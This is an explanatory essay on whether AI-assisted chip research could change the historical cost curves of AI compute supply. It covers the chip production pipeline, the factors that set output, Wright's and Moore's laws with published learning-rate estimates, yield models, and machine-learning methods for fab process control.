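# Could AI-Automated Chip Research Break the Historical Learning Curves in Compute Supply?

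## From chip research to installed computing power

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the large amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. The leading examples are Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. AI chips, like other chips, have gained computing power per dollar along fairly regular curves. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the cost of making a transistor, the tiny electronic switch that chips contain by the billion, was dropping exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, an older regularity also called the learning curve, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, with each doubling of cumulative production. Forecasts of AI progress often extend such curves.

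The curves are not guaranteed to continue. The cost per transistor began to level off around 2012, according to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026). AI chips' performance per dollar has still doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, thanks to better architectures, denser transistors and less precise arithmetic, according to the research group Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Human engineers produced those gains, and AI tools have begun to do some of their work. How much this could change the curves depends on which stage of chipmaking the research affects.

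### From a design to a working data centre

Few companies both design and manufacture chips because the two activities are so different. Nvidia designs chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the leading ones in factories called fabs. Designers first choose the architecture, meaning which arithmetic units the chip will have and how data will reach them. They then write a detailed model of the circuit logic and use specialised software to turn it into a physical layout of transistors and wires, simulating and checking as they go. Each design suits one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. Node names such as 5 nm and 3 nm once gave the size of the smallest feature on the chip but are now only labels.

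This stage ends at tape-out, when the finished design goes to the fab. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, say that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. In the trade press, Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives 1.5 to 2 years for a custom chip from scratch, and HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years from concept to tape-out. Jalapeño is the most prominent case of AI-assisted chip design so far. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip, which runs language models but does not train them, went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with OpenAI's own models speeding up parts of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) counted from the hiring of the first team and got about 16 months. That is still fast, but Broadcom, OpenAI's partner, also reuses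 much of its logic from one custom chip to the next, so outsiders can't tell how much of the saving came from AI.

After tape-out, specialists make the photomasks, plates that work like stencils for each layer of the chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results*, mask makers reported an average of 11 days per mask for nodes between 7 and 11 nm. A chip needs a whole set of masks, so this step takes weeks even when a shop works on several at once.

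The fab then prints the design onto wafers, silicon discs usually 300 mm across. Machines lay down a thin film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through the mask, and etch away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this for each layer, in up to 1,400 steps. For the finest patterns, the fab uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A director of the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote, in an article republished by EMSNow, that a finished wafer takes about 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Perfecting the process for a chip and raising output takes about another 24 weeks.

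The finished wafer is then tested and cut into dozens of large AI dies, or individual chips. The share that work is the yield. In its model of the supply chain, Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for this step, followed by about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing. Packaging AI chips is demanding. TSMC's process, CoWoS, sets the processor dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin slice of silicon that carries dense wiring between them. Each HBM stack has 8 or 12 memory layers on a base die, as SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes. Nvidia's Blackwell chips join two large processor dies and eight HBM stacks. The market-research firm TrendForce put HBM's lead time at over two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, in I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*, so work on the memory has to start about as early as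 work on the processor.

These estimates total 23 to 32 weeks from blank wafer to finished chip. Other firms then mount the chips on boards, build the boards into servers and install the servers in a data centre. In *Nvidia's Ramp*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2023) described a case in which Nvidia orders chips in March, ships boards in July, and a cloud company rents out the servers in November. They called the example fictitious and exaggerated, so the four months from shipping to rental are best read as a slow case.

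Production and construction times limit what faster chip research can do. A tool that halves an 18-month design effort brings a new chip forward by nine months. It doesn't shorten the five to seven months each wafer spends in production, or the time needed to build a fab, which averages 18 to 24 months according to SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022).

### What determines output

Three quantities fix how much computing power the industry adds in a year:

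**computing power added per year = wafers processed × working dies per wafer × performance per die**

If a fab processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 large dies on each, and 70% of the dies work, it produces 420,000 good dies. If packaging then ruins 3% of them, 407,400 chips reach customers, because the processor die in a failed package is lost too. Epoch AI does this calculation in reverse to estimate wafers consumed from chips sold, using yields of 50–85% for dies at advanced nodes and 95–99% for the more mature form of CoWoS.

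Because the factors multiply, a 10% gain in any one of them raises output by 10%, whether it comes from 10% more wafers, a rise in yield from 70% to 77%, or a die that computes 10% faster. But some factors have more room to grow than others. Yield cannot exceed 100%, so a fab at 70% can increase its output by at most a factor of 1.43 by improving yield, however good its engineers or software are. The number of wafers can keep growing as long as someone pays for more fabs and machines and waits for them to be built. Performance per die is not close to a comparable limit, and most of the long-run improvement has come from it.

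Different kinds of research improve each factor. Work on machine throughput, maintenance and scheduling raises the number of wafers an existing fab can process. Defect detection and process control raise yield, as do designs with smaller dies, which fail less often. New nodes, better architectures and new number formats raise performance per die. Memory and packaging are not among the factors, but they can limit total computing power, because a processor die is useless without HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces how the tightest constraint moved from packaging to memory during 2025.

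Shipped computing power grows with both the number of chips and the performance of each chip. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power in those shipments doubled, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The remaining factor of about 1.2 came from a shift to more powerful chips. Across the whole market, the computing power sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Raw performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, which would leave a factor of roughly 1.6 for larger numbers of chips. This split is rough because the two trends cover different periods. It also somewhat overstates the contribution of research. A Blackwell chip holds two large processor dies, so part of its gain over older chips comes from having more silicon per package.

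### Why there are two units

Chips vary too much in performance for a plain count to measure computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, uses a slightly different definition that also accounts for the number of bits in each operation. The two definitions usually give similar results.

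More importantly, both definitions rely on paper specifications. A chip's actual speed when running a model also depends on its memory and its links to other chips. Using an index that includes these factors, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A forecast in H100-equivalents can therefore miss real progress, particularly in memory.

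The people who build data centres and supply them with electricity count in gigawatts instead. A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and servers, networking and cooling roughly double that, so a gigawatt runs about half a million chips. That overhead is uncertain, and it changes the total by several gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw over 10 GW by themselves, and about 30 GW with a multiplier of 2.5 for everything around them. A multiplier of two would give about 24 GW. Chip deals are now often measured in gigawatts too. OpenAI (2025) announced 10 gigawatts of custom chips with Broadcom, with no number of chips in the headline.

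The ratio between the two units changes over time because chips do more computing per watt each year. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled each year while their performance per watt rose 1.34-fold. At that rate, a gigawatt of new chips in five years will do about four times the computing of a gigawatt bought today. Each unit also corresponds to a different bottleneck. Better yield adds installed computing power when fabs are the limit, but when electricity is the limit, extra chips go unused and only better performance per watt helps.

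### Movement, shift and slope

"Breaking the learning curve" can mean three different things, and an invented example separates them. Suppose a unit of computing power costs 100 today, the learning rate is 20%, and cumulative production doubles once a year. AI could then improve matters in any of these ways:

- **Movement along the curve.** Production grows faster, so that cumulative production doubles 1.2 times a year. Each doubling still cuts cost by 20%.
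- **Level shift.** Better tools take a one-time 30% off the cost in the first year. After that, each doubling again cuts cost by 20%.
- **Slope change.** The learning rate rises to 25% and stays there.

| Cost per unit of computing power | Today | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 80 | 32.8 | 10.7 |
| Movement along the curve | 100 | 76.5 | 26.2 | 6.9 |
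| Level shift | 100 | 56 | 22.9 | 7.5 |
| Slope change | 100 | 75 | 23.7 | 5.6 |

Only the slope change breaks the curve in the strict sense. Wright's law describes the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production. In the first case that percentage does not change, so anyone who knew the production figures would have forecast the cost correctly. With the level shift, the same forecaster would make one 30% error and then correctly predict each later percentage fall in cost.

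For a five-year forecast, though, a level shift can matter more than a break in the strict sense. In the example, the level shift still gives slightly lower costs than the slope change at year five, and falls behind only after about five and a half years. Its 30% saving puts costs 1.6 years ahead of schedule, and they stay ahead. That matters a great deal for estimating how much computing power will exist in the early 2030s, even if the curve resumes its old slope afterwards. Movement along the curve also matters, because forecasts usually run on calendar years and faster production growth brings each cost level forward.

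These kinds of change are also hard to tell apart while they are happening. Over roughly the past decade, AI developers learned to work with less precise numbers, going from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and each halving roughly doubled a chip's throughput. For years this must have looked like part of the trend. But Epoch AI judges that most of the easy gains were gone by 2025, because there is little or no room to shrink the numbers further. The move to lower precision was therefore a level shift, or a short run of them. A steady supply of new level shifts would amount to a slope change for as long as it lasted, so an AI system that kept finding them would break the curve even if no single discovery did.

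A single faster chip design or better-run fab can show which factors AI tools can change and by how much. Judging how long the change can last requires knowing, as a baseline, how steady the learning rate of chip manufacturing was before AI tools arrived.

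## How well Wright's law fits chip manufacturing

Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, observed in 1936 that aircraft became cheaper in a regular way as factories built more of them. His law has the form

**C = C₀ · Q^(−b)**

Here C is the cost of one unit, C₀ is the cost of the first unit, and Q is cumulative production, the number of units made so far. The exponent b measures how quickly cost falls as Q grows. Each doubling of Q multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). An exponent of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%, and an exponent of 1 gives 50%.

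Moore's law, in the general form that students of technological change use, leaves production out:

**C = C₀ · e^(−mt)**

C₀ is now the cost at the start, t is time in years, and m is the rate of decline, so cost falls by the same percentage every year however much manufacturers make. Neither formula includes research effort, which AI would multiply. To forecast AI's effect with either law, one has to decide what production or time is a proxy for.

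### Why the two laws look the same

Suppose cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, so that Q = Q₀ · e^(rt). Putting this into Wright's formula gives

**C = C₀ · Q₀^(−b) · e^(−brt)**

This is Moore's law with m = br. The substitution also works backwards. If cost falls exponentially with time for reasons unrelated to production, and production also grows exponentially, a plot of cost against production will follow Wright's law with exponent b = m/r. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. While production grows at a steady rate, both laws give a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so the line is not evidence for one over the other.

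With a learning rate of 20% (b = 0.322) and cumulative output growing 40% a year, cost is multiplied each year by 1.4^(−0.322), or 0.897, a fall of about 10%. An analyst with the prices but no production figures would call this a slow version of Moore's law. Halving cost every two years, the pace usually associated with Moore's law, would take a learning rate of about 51% at the same output growth, because cumulative output doubles only every 2.06 years and cost would have to halve in slightly less than one doubling. With the learning rate still at 20%, cumulative output would have to multiply by 2.9 each year.

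Real chips came closer to the 51% case. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, fitted both laws to a 38-year series for transistors. Cost fell about 39% a year while cumulative production grew about 79% a year, which gives a learning rate of 44%. For DRAM, the main working memory of computers, cost fell 36% a year while cumulative production grew 89% a year, which gives a learning rate of 38%.

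Even large swings in demand do little to help distinguish the laws, because cumulative production smooths them out. When output grows 40% a year, the current year accounts for about 29% of cumulative production. An unexpected 10% increase in this year's output raises cumulative production by 2.9% and, at a 20% learning rate, lowers cost by 0.9%. In the DRAM series, growth in cumulative production varied only about half as much from year to year as growth in annual production.

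### How well the laws forecast

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six rules for forecasting technology costs. It uses cost and production data for 62 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, aluminium and beer, in series of 10 to 39 years. The paper fits each rule to the data available at a past date, then measures the error in its predictions. The rules are Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a rule based on annual production alone, and two combinations, one of cumulative and annual production and the other of cumulative production and time.

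Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Annual production alone did worse at short horizons, which suggests that experience matters as well as factory scale. But forecast errors differed about a tenth as much between rules as between technologies. Sahal's algebra predicts a near-tie between Wright's and Moore's laws when cumulative production grows exponentially, as it roughly did in almost every series. The fitted Wright exponents also clustered tightly around m/r, as the algebra implies. The database had too few series with non-exponential production growth to tell the two laws apart.

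Lafond and colleagues used a method that Farmer and Lafond (2015) developed for Moore's law in *How predictable is technological progress?* to repeat the test on 51 technologies. They modelled year-to-year changes in cost, so that a shock in one year carries over into all later years. They also assumed that the forecaster knew future production exactly, which favoured Wright's law, but it still only slightly outperformed Moore's law.

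The more useful result for AI forecasts is their formula for the size of the errors. In its simplest form, the expected squared error (in logarithms) is

**σ² · (τ + τ²/m)**

where σ is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is now the number of past yearly changes that went into the fit. The τ term comes from new shocks that accumulate along the way. The τ²/m term comes from having misjudged the trend, and it grows faster, so a short history makes long forecasts very poor.

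Their estimates for transistors imply a typical error of a factor of about 1.7 for a five-year forecast and 2.2 for a ten-year one. For DRAM, which had larger shocks, the factors are 2.5 and 3.9. Successive shocks also tend to be correlated, which makes the likely errors larger still.

Errors this large make a break in the curve hard to notice. In the previous section's hypothetical example, a rise in the learning rate from 20% to 25% lowered cost by a factor of 1.4 after five years and 1.9 after ten. Both factors are smaller than the typical error for transistors. A real change of that size could last a decade without standing out from the noise in the cost data, though engineers would probably see it much earlier in the performance of particular tools.

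Other tests give mixed evidence on whether forecasts tend to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. The 2024 review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a group that fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. The actual counts for 2014 to 2018 all fell within the forecast range. But the test did not measure cost per transistor, which was already levelling off by then. In the same review's comparison of six energy technologies, Moore's law, Wright's law and expert judgement all tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

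### Learning rates for particular chips

For years the standard learning rate for semiconductors was 28%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, traced it to a 1979 US Commerce Department study that compared average prices with total output for 1964 to 1975, using data from a Morgan Stanley newsletter. The study combined different products and controlled for no other factors.

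Irwin and Klenow had much better data, covering quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992 across seven generations of DRAM, from 4-kilobit to 16-megabit chips. They did not have the firms' costs, so they inferred them from market prices and each firm's market share, using a standard model of competition in which firms with larger shares earn larger markups. Their estimated learning rates ranged from 10% to 27% and averaged 20%.

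The same study found that one more chip from a firm's own line lowered its costs about three times as much as one more chip from a competitor. But competitors together usually made more than three times as much as any single firm, so most of a firm's total experience still came from them. Learning spread as easily between firms in different countries as between firms in the same country. Experience with one DRAM generation measurably helped with the next in only two of the seven cases. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of DRAM, found that learning is fastest early in a product's life, and that estimates of learning are lower after allowing for firms that make several products at once.

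The newest estimate for the kind of factory that makes AI processors comes from *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024), which uses 17,089 survey responses from chip designers about the wafers they bought from contract manufacturers between 2004 and 2019. The estimated learning rate depends heavily on which experience counts. It is 4.5% if a supplier learns only from its own output at one node, 12.4% if it also learns from its output at other nodes, and 22.3% if it learns from suppliers in other countries as well.

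At the 90 nm node, Taiwan and Japan started with high prices and cut them quickly, while China entered later at a much lower price that then fell slowly. If only China's own output counts as experience, China seems to have learned very little. But if China also benefited from the experience of earlier producers, its low starting price was a result of learning. Goldberg and colleagues prefer this second reading, and they found similar patterns for other latecomers and nodes. Still, each wafer a supplier made itself counted about seven times as much toward learning as a wafer made in another country.

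| Estimate | Product | Period | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | All integrated circuits, by price | 1964–75 | 28% |
| Irwin and Klenow | One DRAM generation | 1974–92 | 20% on average |
| Goldberg and colleagues, own output at one node | Wafers from contract manufacturers | 2004–19 | 4.5% |
| Goldberg and colleagues, all spillovers | Wafers from contract manufacturers | 2004–19 | 22.3% |
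| Lafond and colleagues | DRAM across generations | 37 years | 38% |
| Lafond and colleagues | Transistors across generations | 38 years | 44% |

The gap between the 20% and the 38% for DRAM probably reflects different units more than a disagreement. A 64-kilobit chip is a fixed product, and its learning rate measures how much its production cost falls as firms make more of it. No single chip stayed on sale for 37 years, so the long series has to track something like the cost per bit. Each new generation in Irwin and Klenow's data held four times as many bits as the one before. The long-run curve therefore includes the gains from moving to new generations, which come from research and new equipment, as well as the gains from getting better at making each one.

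The 22.3% likewise measures how the price of a wafer at a given node falls with experience, and leaves out the extra transistors that the next node fits on each wafer. A forecaster who applies this literature's "about 20%" to the cost of computing power therefore misses much of what made computing cheap.

AI tools could affect the two parts quite differently. Better control of an existing production line speeds up learning within a generation. Irwin and Klenow's results suggest that most of this learning has to start again at the next node, while those of Goldberg and colleagues suggest that more of it carries over. Their studies cover different products and decades, and I know of no clear way to reconcile them.

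### What the fits cannot show

The economist William Nordhaus argued that learning from production cannot be separated from technical progress that would have happened anyway. In the algebra above, if true learning has exponent b and outside progress also lowers cost at a rate h per year, fitting Wright's law gives an exponent of b + h/r, which is too large whenever h is positive. In the worked example, cost fell 10% a year and the fitted learning rate was 20%. If outside progress alone had been cutting cost by 5% a year, the true learning rate would be 11%.

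Milk is an extreme case in the data of Lafond and colleagues. Its series tracks performance instead of cost, and performance improved about 2% a year while cumulative production grew about 0.7% a year. Wright's law then gives a learning rate of 83% per doubling, with each doubling taking about a century. Dairy farming surely improved for reasons other than cumulative production. Chip production has grown much faster, so a given amount of outside progress biases the learning rate less, but the fit can't be used to tell how much outside progress there was.

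Time and cumulative production rise together, so the data give little guidance on how much of the fall in cost to attribute to each. Nordhaus proposed an equation that includes both. When Nagy and colleagues tested it, it fitted past data well but made such large and erratic forecasting errors that they dropped it from their comparison. Causation can also run from price to production, since cheaper chips sell in larger numbers.

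Comparing firms helps somewhat. At any one date, some firms have made far more of a chip than others, and progress that reaches all of them equally cannot explain why their costs differ. Goldberg and colleagues use these differences and also remove cost changes common to all suppliers in each quarter. But their spillover term brings back some of the problem because, as they acknowledge, learning across borders may include improvements in suppliers' machines, such as lithography equipment, and so may be "general 'learning' rather than 'learning-by-doing'". Irwin and Klenow had no data on the research that firms did after production began, so some of its benefits may appear in their estimates as learning.

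Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, challenged the link between production and improvement by examining 13 technologies that became much better or cheaper before anyone sold them. There was no production to learn from, so the improvements had to come from deliberate research and development, through new materials, changes in processes, and smaller features. Funk later wrote in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that new materials enabled most of the rapid improvements.

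Chipmakers rely on all three mechanisms, and shrinking features is practically the definition of Moore's law. It is therefore quite plausible that research drove much of the long-run curve while production grew alongside it. The 13 cases show that technologies can improve quickly without volume production, but they don't establish that research drove the curve for chips, because Funk and Magee left open how much each mechanism contributes once production starts.

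#### Prices are not costs

Chipmakers rarely publish unit costs, so most fits use prices, which include profit. In Irwin and Klenow's model, with the demand response they assume, a firm that is alone in the market charges 2.25 times its marginal cost, the cost of one more chip. When competition reduces its share to 18%, it charges 1.11 times marginal cost, so the price halves even without any learning. Irwin and Klenow corrected for this and still got learning rates close to those from a simple fit to prices, partly because the simple fit contains another error in the opposite direction. This suggests that simple price fits are reasonable for DRAM in those years, but the errors may not offset each other for other chips or periods.

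Pricing strategy can also hide learning. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that suppliers in Taiwan, mainly TSMC, gave up 8.6 percentage points of profit margin to sell more and gain experience sooner. A firm that starts with a low price because it expects its costs to fall has less room to cut the price later, so its price curve looks flatter than its cost curve.

For AI chips, a change in profit margins can affect prices more than several years of learning. Nvidia's gross margin was near 75% as of 2024, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI, so buyers paid about four times what its chips cost to produce. If competition pushed the margin down to 50%, the price would halve without any improvement in manufacturing. At a 20% learning rate, it would take about three doublings of cumulative production to achieve the same reduction.

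Shortages have the opposite effect. When memory is the tightest constraint, as it became during 2025, memory makers can raise prices while their own costs stay the same or keep falling. Fitting Wright's law to prices that include such a period would make learning appear to slow or even reverse. When supply caught up, learning would appear to accelerate suddenly, and it would be easy to credit AI tools. Any claim that AI has broken the cost curve therefore needs evidence from yields, machine throughput or performance as well as falling prices.

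#### Time, revenue or investment

If research drives progress, spending should predict progress better than time does. In an informal online exchange among AI forecasters about whether to extrapolate AI trends against time or inputs, one participant argued that Moore's law fits poorly against the chip industry's revenue and investment, and shared charts made with the AI model Claude. Cumulative investment fitted notably better than those measures, but time fitted slightly better still. Delaying the investment figures by three years made no important difference.

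Another participant found this puzzling, because if a huge change in investment would break the trend, a moderate change should at least bend it. The charts also seemed to show that later doublings of cumulative investment had produced more doublings of chip performance than earlier ones, although one would expect progress to get harder. Possible explanations included steps that have to happen in sequence whatever the budget, and better computers helping engineers design better chips.

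This evidence is weak because the participants published no dataset or statistical test, and the fit stopped at 2010, which leaves out the period when progress in transistor costs slowed. The participant who made the charts expected cumulative investment to fit better after 2010, but perhaps only because firms invested less once Moore's law was fading. Smoothly rising series also tend to match other smooth series, which is Sahal's problem again. Still, the exchange is a useful warning against assuming that doubling research effort must have doubled the speed of progress.

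### What more research would do at constant output growth

If AI greatly increased chip research effort while cumulative output kept growing 40% a year, we could distinguish between the readings of Wright's law, which the historical data never allowed.

If production itself causes learning, more research alone doesn't change the cost trend. Cost keeps falling 10% a year at a 20% learning rate, because firms are accumulating experience no faster than before. AI would help only by increasing production, which would move costs along the same curve. A literal reading of Moore's law also predicts no change, since it makes progress depend only on the date. Forecasts that simply extend a trend line through the years assume this, though few people would hold to that reading after a large increase in research.

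If research causes the decline in cost, AI that speeds up research should make cost fall faster. Economists sometimes use a two-factor learning curve, which has separate exponents for cumulative production and cumulative research. If, for illustration, each factor accounted for half of the 10% annual fall and AI made cumulative research grow twice as fast, cost would fall about 15% a year. Anyone fitting the ordinary Wright's law would then find that the learning rate had risen from 20% to about 28%, which is a break in the strict sense.

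Cost would keep falling faster only if research kept growing faster. If AI causes a one-time doubling of annual research and the old growth rate then resumes, cumulative research climbs towards twice the level it would otherwise have reached. Cost would fall unusually fast for some years, then return to its old rate of decline from a lower level.

Production and research may also need each other. Irwin and Klenow noted that learning may not come automatically from experience and may also require managers to monitor the process. Each batch of wafers produces information about what went wrong, but someone has to find the cause and fix it. If engineers' time limits this work, AI could get more learning out of the same number of wafers, and the learning rate would rise with no change in output growth. If the number of wafers is the limit, AI would soon run out of new information to analyze.

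## How factories learn to make working chips, and what machine learning adds

Whether engineers' time or the number of wafers sets the pace depends on what a fab does between one batch and the next. On a new process node many dies fail at first, and engineers raise the yield by repeating the same cycle:

1. The fab runs a batch of wafers, usually 25, through the process.
2. Machines inspect some of the wafers between steps. At the end, testers send signals through every die to find out which ones work.
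3. Engineers look for the cause of the failures. If the dead dies form a ring, for example, an etching machine may be removing material unevenly.
4. They change the recipe, meaning the gas flows, pressures, temperatures and times that a machine uses for one step.
5. The fab runs new wafers with the changed recipe, and the engineers compare them with wafers from the old one.

*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) separates defects caused by stray particles from those caused by a step that went outside its tolerances, such as a hole etched too shallow. Tolerance failures cause more trouble in a new process, because engineers don't yet understand its settings well. Chipmakers therefore develop small groups of steps, called modules, until each gives consistent results. They then join the modules into a full process and deal with the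 problems that appear when steps affect one another.

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that the learning curve came from deliberate work on yield and was not a by-product of production volume. Fabs could learn faster by putting more engineers on experiments, but a new process drew engineers away from older ones, and learning on those suffered. Engineers' time was therefore a limit in the 1990s, and software that did part of their work could have helped on both old and new processes. The study does not show how many engineers a fab could add before it ran short of informative wafers.

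### From defects to yield

The simplest yield model assumes that killer defects land on the wafer at random. If a die has area A and the wafer has an average of D killer defects per square centimetre, the average die receives A·D of them. The chance that a die receives none is

**Y = e^(−A·D)**

A large AI die measures about 8 cm². At 0.2 defects per cm², each die has 1.6 defects on average, and 20% of dies work. At 0.1 defects per cm², 45% work, and at 0.05, 67% work. Eliminating the remaining defects would produce only 1.5 times as many working dies.

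The model underestimates yield for two reasons. Defects tend to cluster, so the same number ruins fewer dies. A common refinement is Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. Designers also include spare circuits. An AI chip contains many copies of the same processing unit, and the manufacturer can switch off the broken ones. Nvidia's H100 has 144 of these units on the die and ships with at most 132 active.

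| Yield at a defect density of | 0.2 per cm² | 0.1 per cm² | 0.05 per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm² die, simple model | 20% | 45% | 67% |
| 8 cm² die, clustered defects (α = 2) | 31% | 51% | 69% |
| 8 cm² die, spares cover 60% of the area | 53% | 73% | 85% |
| 1 cm² die, simple model | 82% | 90% | 95% |

The row with spares assumes defects in 60% of the die's area do no harm, so only the other 3.2 cm² has to be free of defects. The 60% is an illustration, but the resulting yields are close to the 50–85% that Epoch AI assumes for dies at advanced nodes. Spares also leave less to gain from reducing defects. At 0.05 defects per cm², eliminating defects entirely would add only 17% more working dies.

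The table also shows why AI chips benefit more from yield learning than phone chips, which are closer to the size in the last row. Halving the defect density from 0.2 to 0.1 more than doubles the output of 8 cm² dies without spares, but raises the output of 1 cm² dies by only about 10%. A fab pays about the same to process a wafer however many of its dies work, so higher output per wafer lowers the cost of each working chip. In an example from Appleyard and colleagues, a 20% loss in yield raises that cost by 25%.

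### How long past ramps took

Appleyard and colleagues followed eight manufacturing processes for 4-megabit DRAM chips in the early 1990s. They assumed a wafer cost of $1,000, or about $15 per chip if every chip works, and calculated how much more each producer paid per chip than the one with the best yield that month. An early entrant with poor yields paid almost $14 extra, which roughly doubled its costs. One process had an extra cost of $1,466 per chip in its second month, which implies that only about 1% of its chips worked. The extra cost fell to $9 by the seventh month and rose to $51 in the ninth, but from the eleventh month the process usually had the best yield of the eight.

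That recovery was unusual. In the larger group of fabs they studied, those that started with high defect densities found it very hard to catch up, especially on the most advanced processes. Cost differences between the DRAM producers had narrowed after three years but not disappeared.

Still, being late cost more than having poor yields. Prices fell so fast that the eight producers' chips sold for $93 to $112 less in their first month than the same chips had when they first came to market. This gave companies a reason to move a process into the factory before they fully understood it and finish learning there.

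*Yield learning and the sources of profitability in semiconductor manufacturing* (Weber, 2002) also found, using a numerical model, that fast yield learning mattered more for profit than any other factor, while lowering the final defect density brought diminishing returns. The yield formula partly explains the diminishing returns. For an 8 cm² die, a 10% cut in defect density adds 17% to output when the density is 0.2 defects per cm², but only 4% when it is 0.05.

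For recent nodes, the public evidence comes mostly from TSMC, which does not publish absolute defect densities. In April 2025 it showed a chart comparing defect density at its 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm nodes (N7, N5, N3 and N2), from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after. Learning on a modern node therefore continues for more than two years. Defect density fell fastest early on at 5 nm and more gradually at 7 nm. Reporters disagreed about 2 nm. TweakTown's *TSMC's new 2nm node progressing smoothly* puts it level with 5 nm and below the other two, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* puts it below all three in one passage and close to 3 nm in another. In both accounts, 2 nm stayed close to the earlier pattern, even though it was TSMC's first node to use a new transistor structure, the nanosheet.

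TSMC has given yield percentages for a test chip made of 256 megabits of fast memory. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*, the chip's yield on 2 nm rose from over 50% in April 2023 to over 80% a year later. In the simple model, that means killer defects per chip fell by about two-thirds. On A14, the next full generation, yield rose from over 80% in April 2026 to nearly 90% in July, so defects roughly halved in three months. A14 is planned to enter mass production in the second half of 2028, and it passed 80% roughly a year further ahead of mass production than 2 nm did.

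This is the best public sign that yield learning has accelerated. But the percentages are rounded thresholds, and the yield of a repetitive memory chip is a poor guide to the yield of a commercial processor. The acceleration could also have a cause other than AI. A14 uses the second generation of nanosheet transistors, so TSMC's engineers had already solved some of its problems on 2 nm.

### Predicting measurements and correcting recipes

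Machine learning can help at most points in the cycle, starting with measurement. Measuring a wafer is slow and costly, so fabs measure only a sample. In virtual metrology, a model predicts the other wafers' measurements, such as film thickness or hole depth, from sensor readings recorded by the machines that processed them.

*Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?* (Li, Hsieh and Cheng, 2026) compared nine models on 3,622 production samples from six process conditions. TabPFN-3.5, a general model for tables of data, trained on artificial examples, was the most accurate in all six. Engineers can use it on a new process without retraining it. They give it sensor records paired with measured results, and it predicts the results for new wafers.

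The model's average error was 35% to 69% of the standard deviation of the measurements. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 80% if the measurements followed a bell curve, so the model removed more than half of that error in the best case and about a seventh in the worst. Its error was 30% lower than the next-best method's in one diffusion process, but only 0.2% lower in etching. Where nine quite different models end up with similar errors, the sensors may not record what engineers need to know, in which case a better model would not help much.

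Virtual metrology can also fail when production changes. Li and colleagues cite an etching line that began making a new product with the same recipe. The existing model's average error rose from 10 to 44 because processing time affected etch depth much more than before. They point out that their own test may overstate accuracy on later wafers because it did not put the wafers in production order.

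The predictions become more useful when software uses them to adjust the machines. In run-to-run control, the software changes the recipe after each run to cancel slow drift. For example, a machine etching at 2 nm per second should take 50 seconds to reach a depth of 100 nm. If the last hole came out at 98 nm, the full correction would be one extra second. A controller usually applies only part of it, say half a second, because some of the 2 nm error was probably random. Virtual metrology lets the controller act after every wafer, as *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes, though process drift and the shortage of measured wafers make the predictions less reliable. If the prediction is poor, the controller may adjust a machine that was working well.

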